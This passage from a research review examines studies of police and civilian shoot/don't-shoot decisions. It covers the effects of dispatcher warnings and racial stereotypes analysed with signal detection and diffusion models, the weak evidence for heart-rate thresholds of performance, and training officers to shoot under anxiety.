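Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac used the first-person shooter task with a 650-millisecond response window and collected enough decisions to fit an accumulation model. They showed a message for two seconds before the man appeared. Half of these messages said he was armed, which was true 75 percent of the time. The other half didn't mention a weapon, and he was armed in 25 percent of those trials. Participants knew the warnings were usually but not always correct. Every message also gave the man's race, and this seemed to remove the racial bias that students showed without messages.

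In one of the studies, 118 students did the task both with and without messages, while 100 police officers each did only one version.

| Participants and message | Men who were armed | Unarmed men shot | Armed men not shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, warned of a weapon | 75% | 29.2% | 18.9% |
| Students, no messages at all | 50% | 20.7% | 24.0% |
| Students, weapon not mentioned | 25% | 18.5% | 32.9% |
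| Officers, warned of a weapon | 75% | 21.7% | 14.5% |
| Officers, weapon not mentioned | 25% | 13.3% | 25.0% |

The version without messages is a better baseline, because a message that didn't mention a weapon meant that the man was probably unarmed. Compared with no messages, the warning raised the students' false alarms by 8.5 percentage points and reduced their misses by 5.1.

The officers made fewer errors than the students, but the messages affected both groups about equally. Between the two kinds of message, c differed by 0.36 in officers and 0.39 in students, while d′ differed by no more than 0.1 in either group. In the fitted model, the officers were more accurate partly because they got better evidence from the object and partly because they waited for more of it.

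In the model, the effect of the warning came from the drift rates. After a warning, evidence for shooting built up faster when the man held a gun, and evidence for holding fire built up more slowly when he didn't. But the starting point moved slightly away from "shoot". An earlier study with 102 students and 51 officers had produced the same pattern. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people overcorrected for warnings they knew could be wrong. Several participants said they had tried to ignore the warnings. The researchers propose testing this explanation by varying how accurate the warnings are.

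Because the change in starting point was unexpected, Johnson and colleagues checked whether the model was measuring bias properly. They had 102 other students do the task without messages, under two sets of payoffs. Students shot 39 percent of unarmed men when the points favored shooting and 21 percent when they favored holding fire. The starting point moved in the expected direction, which supports the model.

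But the payoffs also changed the drift rates, by about as much as the warnings had. This makes the drift result harder to interpret, because points can't make a phone look more like a gun. Students may have seen the same object but become more willing to count what they saw as a reason to shoot. The warnings could have worked the same way. The model gives fairly good evidence that a warning does more than provide a head start, but much weaker evidence that it changes what people see. Asking participants to pick the exact object from a set of photographs after each decision would test what they saw more directly.

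### When friends and enemies share features

People also go into an encounter with general rules about what an enemy looks like. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) tested what happens when these rules become unreliable. Their 30 participants were employees of a Canadian defense laboratory, students and people from local universities, who each played an infantry soldier in a computer game.

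Participants could distinguish friends from enemies by uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether the figure paused. They completed ten blocks, each with ten friends and ten enemies. In the first and last blocks, all four features were reliable. In each of the other blocks, two friends or two enemies had one feature that belonged to the other side, such as a friend in the enemy's olive uniform.

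Participants shot between 15 and 25 percent of friends. Neither this rate nor d′ changed significantly between blocks, but the criterion did. Bryant and Smith conclude that people required much more evidence before shooting when friends might look like enemies, and slightly less when enemies might look like friends.

The paper misreads the sign of c, so its own formula supports the opposite conclusion. In three of the four blocks with uncertain friends, c was negative, which indicates a bias toward shooting. When two friends walked toward the participant as enemies normally did, participants also shot more of the enemies than in the first block. If anything, most kinds of uncertainty about friends made people more ready to shoot, and most kinds of uncertainty about enemies made them less ready.

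Even this evidence is weak. The value of c did not differ reliably from its first-block value in any other block. The test statistics reported for d′ are identical to those for false alarms, probably because of a copying error, so it is also unclear how steady sensitivity was. And c could have changed even if participants kept the same strategy. An enemy in a friendly uniform is harder to recognize, and missing one of ten enemies lowers the hit rate by ten percentage points, which makes c look more conservative.

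### When following a warning is right

Making the best decisions on average sometimes means shooting more of the unarmed men after a warning, because the warning makes it more likely that a man is armed. In the task that Johnson and colleagues used, the odds that a man was armed were three to one after a message that warned of a weapon and one to three after a message that didn't mention one. With the officers' d′ of about 1.8, the best criterion should have differed by 1.2 between the two, however bad they thought each kind of error was. The officers' criterion differed by only 0.36, so they used the warnings much less than they should have.

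The decision rule that makes the fewest errors overall can still lead to more errors against people whom a warning wrongly describes. If the officers had considered both errors equally bad and set the best criterion after a warning, their error rate on those trials would have fallen from 16 to 14 percent, but they would have shot 37 percent of the unarmed men instead of 22 percent.

Under the payoff formula, if correct decisions carry no extra value, a person should shoot when the odds of a threat are greater than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. A report of a gun multiplies those odds by how many times more often people report a gun when someone is armed than when he isn't.

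In the earlier example, one person in 20 is armed, a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm and the officer's d′ is 2.46. If callers report a gun for 90 percent of armed people and 5 percent of unarmed people, a report multiplies the odds that the person is armed by 18, raising the probability from 5 to 49 percent. The table also includes an officer who believes that callers report a gun for only 0.5 percent of unarmed people.

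| Situation | Best c, given the officer's beliefs | Armed people shot | Unarmed people shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information from a caller | +0.92 | 62% | 2% |
| Report of a gun, reliability judged correctly | −0.26 | 93% | 17% |
| Report of a gun, reliability overrated | −1.20 | 99% | 49% |

An officer who judges the report correctly has good reason to become much more ready to shoot. But overrating the report would prevent about three failures to shoot an armed person and add about 16 wrongful shootings in every 100 encounters that follow such reports.

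It is hard to say whether Taylor's officers trusted the dispatcher's update too much. The update could not help them predict the object in the experiment, because Taylor chose the object at random, but they had no way of knowing that. Their reaction may have been reasonable if dispatchers' reports of guns are usually right. It would be useful to know how accurate these reports are and how accurate officers believe them to be.

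Reports can also come to sound more certain as people pass them on. In 2014, a caller in Cleveland told the emergency services that someone was pointing a pistol that was "probably fake". The dispatcher didn't pass on that doubt, and an officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving. Johnson and colleagues suggest that dispatchers ask callers how sure they are and tell the officers. A dispatch center director told the researchers that some callers lie about a weapon to get a faster response, and this wouldn't help with those calls.

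An officer who knows exactly how often callers are wrong can still give a report too much weight. A phone that a caller mistook for a gun probably looks more like a gun than most phones do, so the officer is also more likely to mistake it for one. If he treats the report and his own first glance as independent evidence, he counts the same resemblance twice. A supervisor who checks a machine's identification against the image the machine used could make the same error.

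## Racial stereotypes and the decision to shoot

Unlike a dispatcher's report about one man, a stereotype is an expectation about everyone in a group, so an officer may apply it to someone he knows nothing about. In 1999, four plain-clothes officers looking for a rape suspect in the Bronx fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed 22-year-old West African immigrant who had reached into his pocket. Nobody can know whether they would have fired at a White man, but Correll, Park and colleagues introduced the first-person shooter task in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002) to test whether race affects such decisions in general.

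### The original experiments

Ten Black and ten White men posed for the photographs, each twice with a gun and twice with a can, camera, phone or wallet. Race therefore did not predict whether a man was holding a gun. Later versions of the task used the same scoring.

In the first experiment, 40 students had 850 milliseconds to respond. They made errors in about 4 percent of trials, and race mainly affected their speed. In the second, the limit was 630 milliseconds and each point was worth a cent. The 39 students in the analysis made many more errors, and race affected their errors rather than their speed.

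| Measure | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Time to shoot an armed man (850 ms limit) | 544 ms | 554 ms |
| Time to choose "don't shoot" for an unarmed man (850 ms limit) | 634 ms | 623 ms |
| Unarmed men shot (630 ms limit) | 16% | 12% |
| Armed men not shot (630 ms limit) | 7% | 12% |
| d′ (630 ms limit) | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| c (630 ms limit) | −0.24 | 0.03 |

The students told guns from harmless objects equally well whether the man was Black or White, but they needed less evidence to shoot a Black man. Given the points and the students' d′, the best criterion is about −0.28. The students were close to this for Black men and too cautious with White men. The points gave them equal reason to favor shooting whatever the man's race.

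Individual photographs had a large effect on the results. More than 90 percent of the students shot one particular unarmed Black man, and another man had a stripe on his shorts that looked like a gun. The published figures leave out the six most misleading pictures. When the researchers included them, the students no longer shot significantly more unarmed Black men than unarmed White men, although the other results held. With only ten men in each group, some of the remaining difference could come from how particular men stood or held things.

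Race apparently affected the students' decisions even though they had paid little attention to the men. Afterwards, they could not tell faces they had seen in the task from new ones.

### Knowing a stereotype and believing it

People may know that others see Black men as dangerous without believing it themselves. In a third experiment, Correll and colleagues asked 45 students about their own beliefs and about what they thought White Americans in general believed. Students who thought White Americans saw Black people as more violent and dangerous tended to show more racial bias in their response times (r = 0.37). The bias was not significantly related to students' own stated beliefs (r = 0.05) or to their scores on prejudice questionnaires (r = 0.14).

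With so few students, the first correlation could plausibly be from 0.09 to 0.60, so the contrast with the other two is uncertain. Students may also have hidden their own views. Better evidence comes from a fourth experiment, in which 25 Black and 21 White adults did the task at bus stations, malls and food courts in Denver. Both groups were slower to clear unarmed Black men and faster to shoot armed ones, and the two differences added up to 25 milliseconds in each group. Black participants were probably not prejudiced against Black people, but they would have known the stereotype.

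### Police officers and the public

*Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared 124 Denver police officers, 113 officers from 14 states at a training seminar, and 127 members of the public at Denver motor vehicle offices. These experiments used photographs of 50 men, so the results depended less on a few pictures. The researchers then repeated the comparison under a shorter time limit with 31 officers and 45 members of the public.

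In the table, response-time bias is how much longer people took to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men, plus how much longer they took to shoot armed White men than armed Black men.

| Group and time limit | c, Black men | c, White men | Response-time bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver public, 850 ms | −0.09 | −0.03 | 24 ms |
| Denver officers, 850 ms | −0.03 | 0.01 | 28 ms |
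| Officers from 14 states, 850 ms | 0.01 | 0.01 | 21 ms |
| Denver public, 630 ms | −0.30 | −0.19 | Not significant |
| Denver officers, 630 ms | −0.07 | −0.12 | Not significant |

Officers distinguished guns from harmless objects better than the public did, with an average d′ of 2.27 compared with 1.43 under the short time limit. Correll and colleagues conclude that the stereotype still slows officers down when a man doesn't fit it, but that training helps them keep it from affecting their final decision.

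The first comparison gives this conclusion only weak support. The Denver officers' criterion differed by 0.04 between Black and White men, not much less than the public's 0.06, and their difference was close to significant (p = 0.07). The racial difference did not vary reliably among the three groups (p = 0.16). The second comparison is more convincing because the officers' difference was slightly in the opposite direction, but it included only 31 officers.

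Training may not be the reason either, since people who become police officers could differ from the public before they join. The researchers therefore had 58 students do the task twice on each of two days. In the second round on each day, the students' criterion no longer depended on race, but their response times still did. The bias in the criterion had returned by the start of the second day, 48 hours later, so one short session had no lasting effect.

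Studies of officers elsewhere have also found bias in response times, including *The World Is Not Black and White*, by Sadler, Correll and colleagues. Among the officers from 14 states, this bias was larger in those who worked in bigger cities (r = 0.31) and in places with more violent crime (r = 0.20). This may be because these officers meet more Black suspects, which reinforces the association between race and crime. But neither city size nor violent crime was related to bias in the criterion.

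A delay of 10 or 15 milliseconds in recognizing a phone does no harm if the officer is waiting to see what the object is, but it leaves him that much less time to stop if he has already begun to fire.

### Which part of the decision race changes

A signal detection analysis can't explain why race affected response times under one time limit and errors under another. Pleskac and colleagues tried to explain both with the drift diffusion model, using four datasets from 318 White students in total.

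They considered two ways in which race could produce the usual pattern. It could move the starting point closer to "shoot", which is roughly what people mean by "trigger-happy". But the man and the object appear together, so people would have to register his race before they take in anything about the object. Alternatively, race could change the evidence, so that a gun looks more convincing, or a harmless object less harmless, when a Black man holds it.

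The third data set supported a change in the evidence, because in the model the effect of race came from harmless objects rather than guns. The starting point is the same whatever the man is holding, so moving it could not produce an effect limited to one kind of object. The evidence from guns had seemed to matter in the earlier data, so the researchers ran a larger fourth study. They describe the overall effect as multifaceted and note that race could affect different parts of the process in opposing ways. For example, people worried about appearing prejudiced might gather more evidence before deciding about a Black man.

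A change in the evidence can also explain why the time limit matters. Suppose a phone normally gives a drift rate of 3 toward "don't shoot", but only 2.7 when a Black man is holding it. People might set the boundaries 1.36 apart under a longer time limit and 1.0 apart under a shorter one.

| Boundary separation | Extra time to decide about a Black man | Extra wrongful shootings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 20 ms | 0.8 percentage points |
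| 1.0 | 11 ms | 1.6 percentage points |

The change in evidence is identical in both rows, but hurrying roughly halves the effect of that change on response time and doubles its effect on errors. A signal detection analysis of the same four data sets failed to detect the racial bias in the first, and found that race affected the criterion by different amounts under different time limits.

The model is consistent with the finding that people have a lower criterion (c) for Black men, since c also falls if every object they hold looks more like a gun. But it casts doubt on the usual interpretation, that people see the object equally well and knowingly or unknowingly accept weaker evidence when the man is Black.

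The 521 participants tested by Burd and colleagues showed a different pattern. Their criterion was lower for Black men (−0.04) than for White men (0.03), yet they shot unarmed Black and White men about equally often. They shot 87 percent of armed Black men and 83 percent of armed White men. Their d′ was also higher for Black men (2.22, compared with 1.99). A general shift toward shooting Black men would also have led them to shoot more unarmed Black men. Guns may have seemed more convincing when Black men held them, or may have been easier to see in those photographs. In either case, a lower criterion for one group does not always mean that more unarmed people in that group get shot.

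### Officers who were slower to shoot Black suspects

*The Reverse Racism Effect* (James, James and Vila, 2016) found the opposite bias in a life-size video simulator. Eighty patrol officers from Spokane, Washington, faced up to 24 filmed scenes each, including domestic disturbances, vehicle stops and robberies. They took an average of 1.32 seconds to shoot armed Black suspects and 1.09 seconds to shoot armed White ones. They shot unarmed White suspects in 54 of 387 scenes (14 percent) and unarmed Black suspects in 2 of 274 (1 percent).

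The same officers took the Implicit Association Test, which infers mental associations from how quickly people sort pictures. The results indicated that 96 percent associated Black faces with weapons. Their scores did not predict whom they shot, but a link would have been hard to detect because nearly all the officers showed the same association and there were only two wrongful shootings of Black suspects.

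The paper describes officers as "slightly more than three times less likely" to shoot unarmed Black suspects, but its counts give odds 22 times lower. The natural logarithm of 22 is 3.1, so the paper probably reports the raw coefficient from its statistical model instead of the odds ratio. The corrected effect corresponds to a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations in the cut-off, compared with 0.89 when a dispatcher wrongly told officers that a man seemed to be holding a gun. It would be surprising if a suspect's race mattered that much more than a report of a gun, so other explanations need close examination.

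The most serious concern is the choice of scenes. James and colleagues think it very unlikely that the scenes caused the effect, because the suspects' behavior, language, distance and movement were matched. But the scenes used different actors and were not exact copies. An officer who attended all four sessions met seven unarmed White suspects and five unarmed Black ones. If everyone saw the same scenes, officers watched each scene with an unarmed White suspect about 55 times in total, so a single scene that nearly everyone misjudged could account for all 54 errors. This is a realistic possibility, because more than 90 percent of students misjudged one photograph in the original computer task. The paper doesn't report errors for each scene.

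Two earlier studies by the group found the same bias, but they seem to have used the same collection of films. Filming every scene with both Black and White actors would be a better check, and the group has since done this for a different set of scenarios.

Officers may also have been careful because they knew researchers were watching. The researchers reply that neither the officers nor the staff who tested them knew that race was of interest, and that the association test was hidden among an hour of other tests. They also argue that 200 milliseconds is too short for a deliberate attempt to look unbiased. This argument is weak because an officer who has decided in advance to be careful with Black suspects doesn't need to deliberate again each time. They argue more convincingly that officers expect people to watch and record them on the street too, so some of the same caution could occur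 there.

The sample is also narrow. All the officers were volunteers from one department, 76 of the 80 were White, and only 58 completed all four sessions.

The explanation given in the simulator study is that officers fear the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black suspect. In signal detection terms, this makes a false alarm worse for the officer and so raises the best criterion for Black suspects, which fits both the slower shots and the fewer wrongful shootings. It could also explain why the results differ from those of the computer task, because pressing the wrong key has no such consequences. The computer task's response window of 630 milliseconds also leaves participants little time to override a first impression out of caution, whereas officers in the simulator typically took more than a second to shoot.

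### Dangerous surroundings

If race matters because people take it as a sign of danger, other signs of danger should also make them readier to shoot. In *Dangerous enough*, Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2010) had 55 non-Black students do the computer task twice with a limit of 630 milliseconds, once with the men in the usual neutral scenes and once with the men among dilapidated buildings, dumpsters and graffiti. The researchers first checked that people found objects about equally fast in both kinds of scene.

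| Scene and man | Unarmed men shot | Armed men not shot | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, White | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.04 |
| Neutral, Black | 16.0% | 9.6% | −0.11 |
| Dangerous, White | 14.9% | 11.2% | −0.06 |
| Dangerous, Black | 14.7% | 10.1% | −0.10 |

The racial difference in the criterion shrank from 0.15 to 0.03, and d′ did not reliably change. In the dangerous scenes, students became more ready to shoot White men and were about as ready as before to shoot Black men. Correll and colleagues suggest that one clear sign of danger is enough to put people on the defensive, and that a second adds little.

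The result needs replication, because the change in the racial difference was only just significant (p = 0.047) and was not significant (p = 0.07) when the researchers included two participants with unusual results. The dangerous scenes also added few wrongful shootings. Students shot 1.5 percentage points more of the unarmed White men, and most of the change came from shooting more of the armed ones.

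Even so, the experiment shows that a smaller racial difference can mean people have become less careful with the group they used to treat better. The same could happen in actual police work. Correll and colleagues cite a study by Terrill and Reisig of 24 police beats in Indiana and Florida, in which officers used more force against Black suspects, but not after the analysis accounted for neighborhood disadvantage.

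### How a stereotype differs from a threat to the shooter

Stereotypes and threats can both lower the criterion, but stereotypes usually have the smaller effect. In four of these experiments, civilians had a limit of 630 milliseconds and saw the usual neutral scenes. Their average criterion, weighted by the number of participants, was about 0.09 lower for Black men, although Burd and colleagues' participants largely determine that average. For the 268 officers in the 2007 experiments, the average difference was about 0.01. In the cannon experiment, threat lowered the criterion by at least 0.14, provided it did not make officers fire at fewer armed suspects.

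Someone who may get hurt has a reason to worry more about failing to shoot an armed man. But in the computer task, race changes neither the chance that a man is armed nor the points at stake, so nothing in the task justifies treating Black men differently. The two shifts also affect different people, since a frightened officer is more dangerous to anyone who appears, while a stereotype puts one group at greater risk.

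The effects of threat and race may not simply add up. If one sign of danger is enough to make officers shoot, those facing the cannon should show a smaller racial difference than those who are safe, because they would shoot more unarmed White suspects. Researchers could test this by repeating the cannon experiment using the same scenes filmed with both Black and White actors.

A stereotype can influence people who are in no danger, as it did the students at their computers, so moving a supervisor to a safe room would not remove its influence. Hiding a person's face and skin color on the display might help, provided the machine's own identification did not depend on those features.

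## Claims that performance changes at fixed heart rates

The officers facing the cannon had higher heart rates and shot more surrendering suspects. Many police trainers go further and claim that heart rate by itself shows which abilities a person has left. In the usual version, fine motor skills fail near 115 beats per minute, performance peaks between 115 and 145, complex skills fail above 145, and thinking breaks down near 175. Police Chief Magazine's *The Impact of Stress in Critical Incidents* describes a similar version, still in circulation, in which reasoning is lost completely at 170. If any version were right, a heart monitor could show when someone was no longer fit to make a decision.

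### Where the numbers come from

The best-known source for these claims is a chart in *On Combat* (2004), by Dave Grossman and Loren Christensen. The martial-arts blogger martialvitality, in *Quit Playing Games with My Heart* (2017), traced the chart to a 1997 encyclopedia article by Grossman and Bruce Siddle. *On Combat* credits Siddle, who wrote *Sharpening the Warrior's Edge* (1995), with pioneering the link between specific heart rates and performance. According to martialvitality, Siddle did no experiments of his own and relied on two studies of exercise.

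One of these was Levitt and Gutin's 1971 paper, *Multiple choice reaction time and movement time during physical exertion*. Siddle reports that people in that study did best on a five-choice reaction task at 115 beats per minute and worst at 175. The other was Levitt's 1972 dissertation, in which people on a treadmill did best between 115 and 145 beats per minute and less well at 80 and 175.

Both studies measured how quickly people chose and moved, so they could not show when dexterity or reasoning fails. The thresholds also appear to be the exercise levels the experimenters chose, since Siddle mentions only 80, 115, 145 and 175 beats per minute. If so, the results show that people did worse at 175 than at 145, but not that either rate is a threshold. Testing people at 100, 130 and 160 might have given trainers different thresholds.

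How much a high heart rate impairs performance varies, even during exercise. Bender and McGlynn (1976), in *The effect of various levels of strenuous to exhaustive exercise on reaction time*, tested ten people on a treadmill three times, a week apart. Reactions slowed as the exercise got harder, but the effect shrank over the three tests.

Grossman and Christensen advise caution about the exact numbers, which they say depend on training and fitness. They also say that the numbers apply only when fear or "survival stress" raises the heart rate, so someone who reaches 200 by sprinting should not expect the same effects. This distinction is reasonable, but as martialvitality points out, it conflicts with the evidence Siddle used, because it rules out Levitt's experiments, which raised heart rates through exercise.

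The distinction also undermines the common training method of having officers exercise before practicing their skills, to raise their heart rate to the level of a real incident. By Grossman's own account, a heart rate raised by exercise does not have the same effect on performance as one raised by fear.

The figures also appear in peer-reviewed research. *Stress Levels Escalate When Repeatedly Performing Tasks Involving Threats* (Bertilsson, Niehorster and colleagues, 2019) measured Swedish officers' heart rates during four short scenarios. It states that severe effects on motor skills typically appear above 145 beats per minute, citing Siddle and a 2009 study of whether pressure worsens officers' arrest and self-defense skills. Evidence that pressure worsens those skills would not show that the effects become severe above 145. The Swedish experiment could not test the threshold either, because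 the officers' heart rates averaged only about 120 and the researchers did not analyze their performance.

In a passage from *Police Performance Under Stress* that martialvitality quotes, Vonk (2008) writes that Siddle's book discussed how the best level of arousal depends on the task and the person, but that police courses rarely mention this. Vonk, a police officer with a degree in exercise science, thought it virtually impossible to find one range that suits everyone.

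### Heart rates in police work

Di Nota, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Physiological Responses to Organizational Stressors Among Police Managers*, collected heart rates from earlier police studies and measured those of 25 Finnish police managers. Each peak in the table is an average of the participants' highest heart rates.

| People and situation | Measure | Beats per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Finnish special-response officers, scenarios | Peak | 161 |
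| 17 Swedish cadets, critical-incident scenario | Peak | 158 |
| 24 Finnish and Canadian tactical officers, scenarios | Peak | 149 |
| 24 Finnish and Canadian tactical officers, real incidents | Peak | 146 |
| 57 Canadian officers, scenarios | Peak | 116 |
| 36 Dutch officers, high-threat scenario | Average | 97 |
| Finnish managers, live command exercise | Peak | 105 |
| Finnish managers, command exercise on a computer | Peak | 85 |

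Officers in several samples therefore passed 145 and carried on working. Their performance may have suffered, but it did not collapse.

The Dutch result is a bigger problem for the theory. The 36 officers appear to be the same officers who made more wrongful shots with the cannon on, yet their heart rates averaged 97 beats per minute, well below the lowest rate at which performance is supposed to fail. Another group of 27 Dutch officers, whose aim got worse when an opponent shot back, averaged 99. These averages may hide brief peaks, but they suggest that threat can change decisions and worsen aim without a racing heart.

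Evidence on high heart rates comes from real calls. *Stress-Activity Mapping* (Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues, 2019) recorded the heart rates of 64 Canadian officers over 116 shifts. The officers averaged 83 beats per minute, but their highest rate in a shift averaged 148, and one officer reached 203.

One of these officers was driving to a reported assault at a McDonald's when the dispatcher said the suspect might have a gun. His heart rate reached 170 before he got out of the car. He then confronted the man through the drive-through window, carbine in hand, and found him holding a screwdriver and a spatula. The man dropped them when told to, but later took a fighting stance, and the officer switched to a stun weapon. This single case is weak evidence, and his heart rate may have fallen by then. Still, an officer whose reasoning had collapsed would be unlikely to have responded this way,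 particularly after a warning about a gun.

*Physiological impact of stress inoculation training in police* cites even higher heart rates, of 185 to 198 beats per minute, in officers driving urgently to a domestic incident. Police Chief Magazine mentions motorcycle racers who ride a whole race at over 190, but they are weaker evidence because Grossman could reply that much of this comes from exertion, which is harder to argue for someone sitting in a patrol car.

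### Why the same rate can mean different things

Heart rate rises with exertion as well as fear, and the two often occur together in police work. In the 2019 study, Baldwin and colleagues used GPS and a foot sensor to separate their effects. Each extra kilometer per hour added about 2.5 beats per minute. Walking at an ordinary pace therefore added about 13 beats per minute, while using a firearm added about 8 after the researchers accounted for movement.

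People also have different resting heart rates. The officers' resting rates during a shift ranged from 40 to 85 beats per minute, partly because fitter people tend to have slower hearts. To reach 115, the officer at 40 would need a rise of 75 beats per minute, while the officer at 85 would need a rise of only 30. Heart rate also depends on posture, and is usually higher when a person is sitting than when lying down.

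Even a sudden change in heart rate can be hard to interpret. The Swedish officers' heart rates rose when an instructor called an end to the scenario. Bertilsson and colleagues think the command may have startled them, but the officers also began walking back to the waiting room at that point.

Fear and exercise can also affect the body differently at the same heart rate. Exercise widens blood vessels near the skin, whereas psychological stress may narrow them. Grossman's distinction between fear and exercise therefore has some physiological basis, but it is also a reason not to predict performance from heart rate alone.

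Anticipating a threat can even slow the heart, as it did in the recruits waiting for an opponent to draw. The heart can also slow when there is no danger. In *Reaction Time and Heart Rate Between the GET SET and GO of Simulated Races* (Stern, 1976), people's hearts typically sped up while they waited to start, then slowed in the final second. A falling heart rate may therefore mean that someone is about to act rather than calming down.

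### Arousal and errors in one realistic scenario

Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022), in *A Reasonable Officer*, tested whether more aroused officers perform worse. They sent 122 Canadian officers to a staged call at an apartment. A man at a table held a knife to his own throat and threatened suicide. He eventually threw down the knife but later pulled out a gun and fired. Once the officer had shot him, a bystander quickly pulled out a phone, pointed it and said he was recording. The officers wore belts that would give them a strong shock if the gunman hit them.

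Thirty-four officers, or 28 percent, made at least one error in using lethal force. Nine (7 percent) shot the man while he was threatening only himself with the knife, 20 (16 percent) shot the bystander, and five (4 percent) did both. The researchers call the first a decision error and the second a mistake of fact. They ran no low-stress version of the scenario, so they couldn't determine how many of these errors stress caused.

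During the most dangerous phase, officers' peak heart rates averaged 150 beats per minute and had almost no correlation (0.01) with their overall performance ratings. This is fairly strong evidence against a sharp drop in performance at 145. If the peaks followed a bell curve, about 60 percent of officers passed that rate. If passing it had lowered performance by one standard deviation, the correlation should have been about −0.35. A much smaller drop could have gone unnoticed.

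Most officers reported some tunnel vision, but their scores for such perceptual distortions were not significantly related to heart rate or performance. Trainers may therefore be right that perception often narrows in a crisis but wrong that this happens at a particular heart rate.

Officers with a higher score on a different measure, the sympathetic index, did have lower performance ratings in the dangerous phase (r = −0.29). Software calculates this index from the average heart rate and the variation between beats to estimate activity in the nerves that prepare the body for action. Ratings were about 0.6 percentage points lower for each extra unit of the index, and about 3 points higher for each step up an eight-level scale of training.

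Each additional unit was also associated with 25 percent higher odds of shooting the man with the knife, though the true figure could plausibly be from 7 to 45 percent. For an officer with a 10 percent chance of making this error, one more unit would raise the chance to 12 percent, and 4.7 more units (one standard deviation) would raise it to 24 percent.

The index did not predict which officers shot the bystander. That decision required telling a phone from a gun, which is what most shoot/don't-shoot experiments test. With the man holding the knife, officers could see the weapon and instead had to judge whether he was a danger to anyone else.

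Shooting the man may itself have raised officers' arousal, since the dangerous phase lasted about three minutes and included what happened after they fired.

Baldwin and colleagues report that the odds of the decision error were 5.7 times higher at the highest index value than at the lowest. The sixfold figure in the Force Science article mentioned earlier probably comes from this result. The 5.7 seems to come from adding 25 percent for each of 23 units. Compounding the increase would make the odds about 160 times higher, but only 14 officers made the error, so an estimate for such extremes is not reliable.

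A steady rise in the odds is also different from a threshold. The statistical model assumed that every unit multiplied the odds by the same amount, so it could not have shown a point at which performance suddenly fails. To look for a threshold, researchers would have to compare this model with one that allows a sudden change and check whether the change occurs at the same point in other officers.

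### What a wider review found

*Heart rate variability in police research* (Andersen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies with 4,764 participants. In acute police situations, weaker slowing of the heart by the vagus nerve and greater sympathetic activation generally went with poorer performance. But the studies measured heart rate variability in many ways, and the review did not weight them by quality. One of the studies, with 19 German recruits, found no link between vagal activity and shooting accuracy.

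Heart rate variability is also harder to interpret than heart rate when people are active. Movement, posture, speech, breathing, caffeine and medication all affect it. An officer who shouts commands while moving through an apartment changes several of these at once. The review lists the 2022 scenario among the studies that did not control for movement and breathing, except while a subset of the officers rested. It concludes that no one should use variability to select staff or judge their fitness for duty.

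### What it would take to judge a supervisor

Supervisors at a console move little, so physical effort is less likely to confuse the measurement, but their heart rates may hardly change even under stress. The managers' heart rates peaked at 85 beats per minute when they handled a simulated mass shooting on a computer, and at 119 when they refused an actor a promotion and he started shouting. A limit of 115 would have excluded some of them from the promotion meeting but almost none from the shooting exercise.

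The correlation in the 2022 scenario is also too weak to judge individuals by. If both measures follow bell curves, only about 38 percent of the officers in the most aroused quarter would also be in the worst-performing quarter, compared with 25 percent by chance. Removing the most aroused quarter from duty would therefore mostly remove officers who were not among the worst-performing quarter.

A useful test would have to use the supervisor's own task. Researchers would need many decisions from each supervisor at different levels of arousal, with arousal measured against that person's normal readings in the same chair. They would need to record false alarms and misses separately, because a supervisor who approves too many targets and one who rejects too many might have the same heart rate. They would then need to check whether the readings predicted errors on other days and in other supervisors.

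Even an accurate alarm might not improve decisions, because handing over to a colleague takes time and the colleague may know less about what is happening. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing whether a supervisor who sets off the alarm continues or hands over.

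## Training officers to decide under anxiety

No heart rate marks the point at which judgment fails, so taking people off a decision because they are aroused would be a crude remedy. The alternative is to train them to decide well while anxious. Several experiments on such training have had encouraging results, but the best-known ones measured how accurately officers shot. Training may improve accuracy without improving officers' choices about whom to shoot.

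Confusing shooting accuracy with the hit rate can make training look better than it is. If a course fully restored the aim of the officers in the cannon experiment but they still shot as many surrendering suspects, anyone who used accuracy as the hit rate would calculate that the officers' d′ under threat had risen from 1.68 to 1.89.

### Aiming while someone shoots back

*When failure is not an option* describes an early experiment in which officers practiced against an opponent who fired back with colored cartridges. Nine officers trained this way, while eight others practiced on cardboard targets. Each group had three one-hour sessions. Before training, both groups shot worse at an opponent who fired back than at cardboard. Afterward, return fire no longer worsened the shooting of the officers who had practiced against it, but it affected the other group as much as before.

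The two groups' practice differed in more than danger, because the cardboard targets didn't move or look like people. The officers who trained against an opponent may simply have got used to shooting at a person.

Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans made a fairer comparison in 2011. They tested all 27 officers against a live opponent, who shot back in one condition to make it more frightening. One group practiced with anxiety and the other without it. After training, return fire no longer reduced the first group's accuracy, but it still reduced the other group's. The benefit remained four months later. The researchers thought it might come from officers paying more visual attention to what mattered for the task.

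Each group had only about 13 officers, so a small loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. But two experiments had similar results, and the second showed that the benefit can last for months, so practice under return fire probably does protect aim. Neither experiment measured whether officers chose the right people to shoot. In the 2022 meta-analysis, experience was associated with better aim under pressure but not with better decisions, so improved aim is weak evidence that the training also improves judgment.

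### Why wrongful shots may survive practice

The errors persisted in the same Dutch group's 2015 training study, where threat raised wrongful shootings about as much as it had in the cannon experiment.

Such errors are hard to train away, perhaps partly because the shots come so early. In the cannon experiment, officers who shot wrongly fired so soon that they had little time to check the suspect's hands. An officer may sincerely resolve to hold fire when he sees empty hands, but this helps only if he sees them before he commits to the shot. Training would have to change what he does earlier, for example by getting him to hold the muzzle lower or to wait until he sees the hands before starting to squeeze the trigger.

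Incentives may be another reason. If officers shoot early because getting hit hurts, practice will change their choices only if it changes how much they mind the pain. Suppose a miss seems twice as bad as a false alarm when they first face the cannon, but only one and a half times as bad once they are used to the pellets. For the hypothetical officer with a d′ of 2.46, and with half the suspects armed, the best criterion would move from −0.28 to −0.16, and false alarms would fall from 17 to 14 percent. This improvement might disappear on the street, because bullets are just as dangerous to an officer who has got used to pellets.

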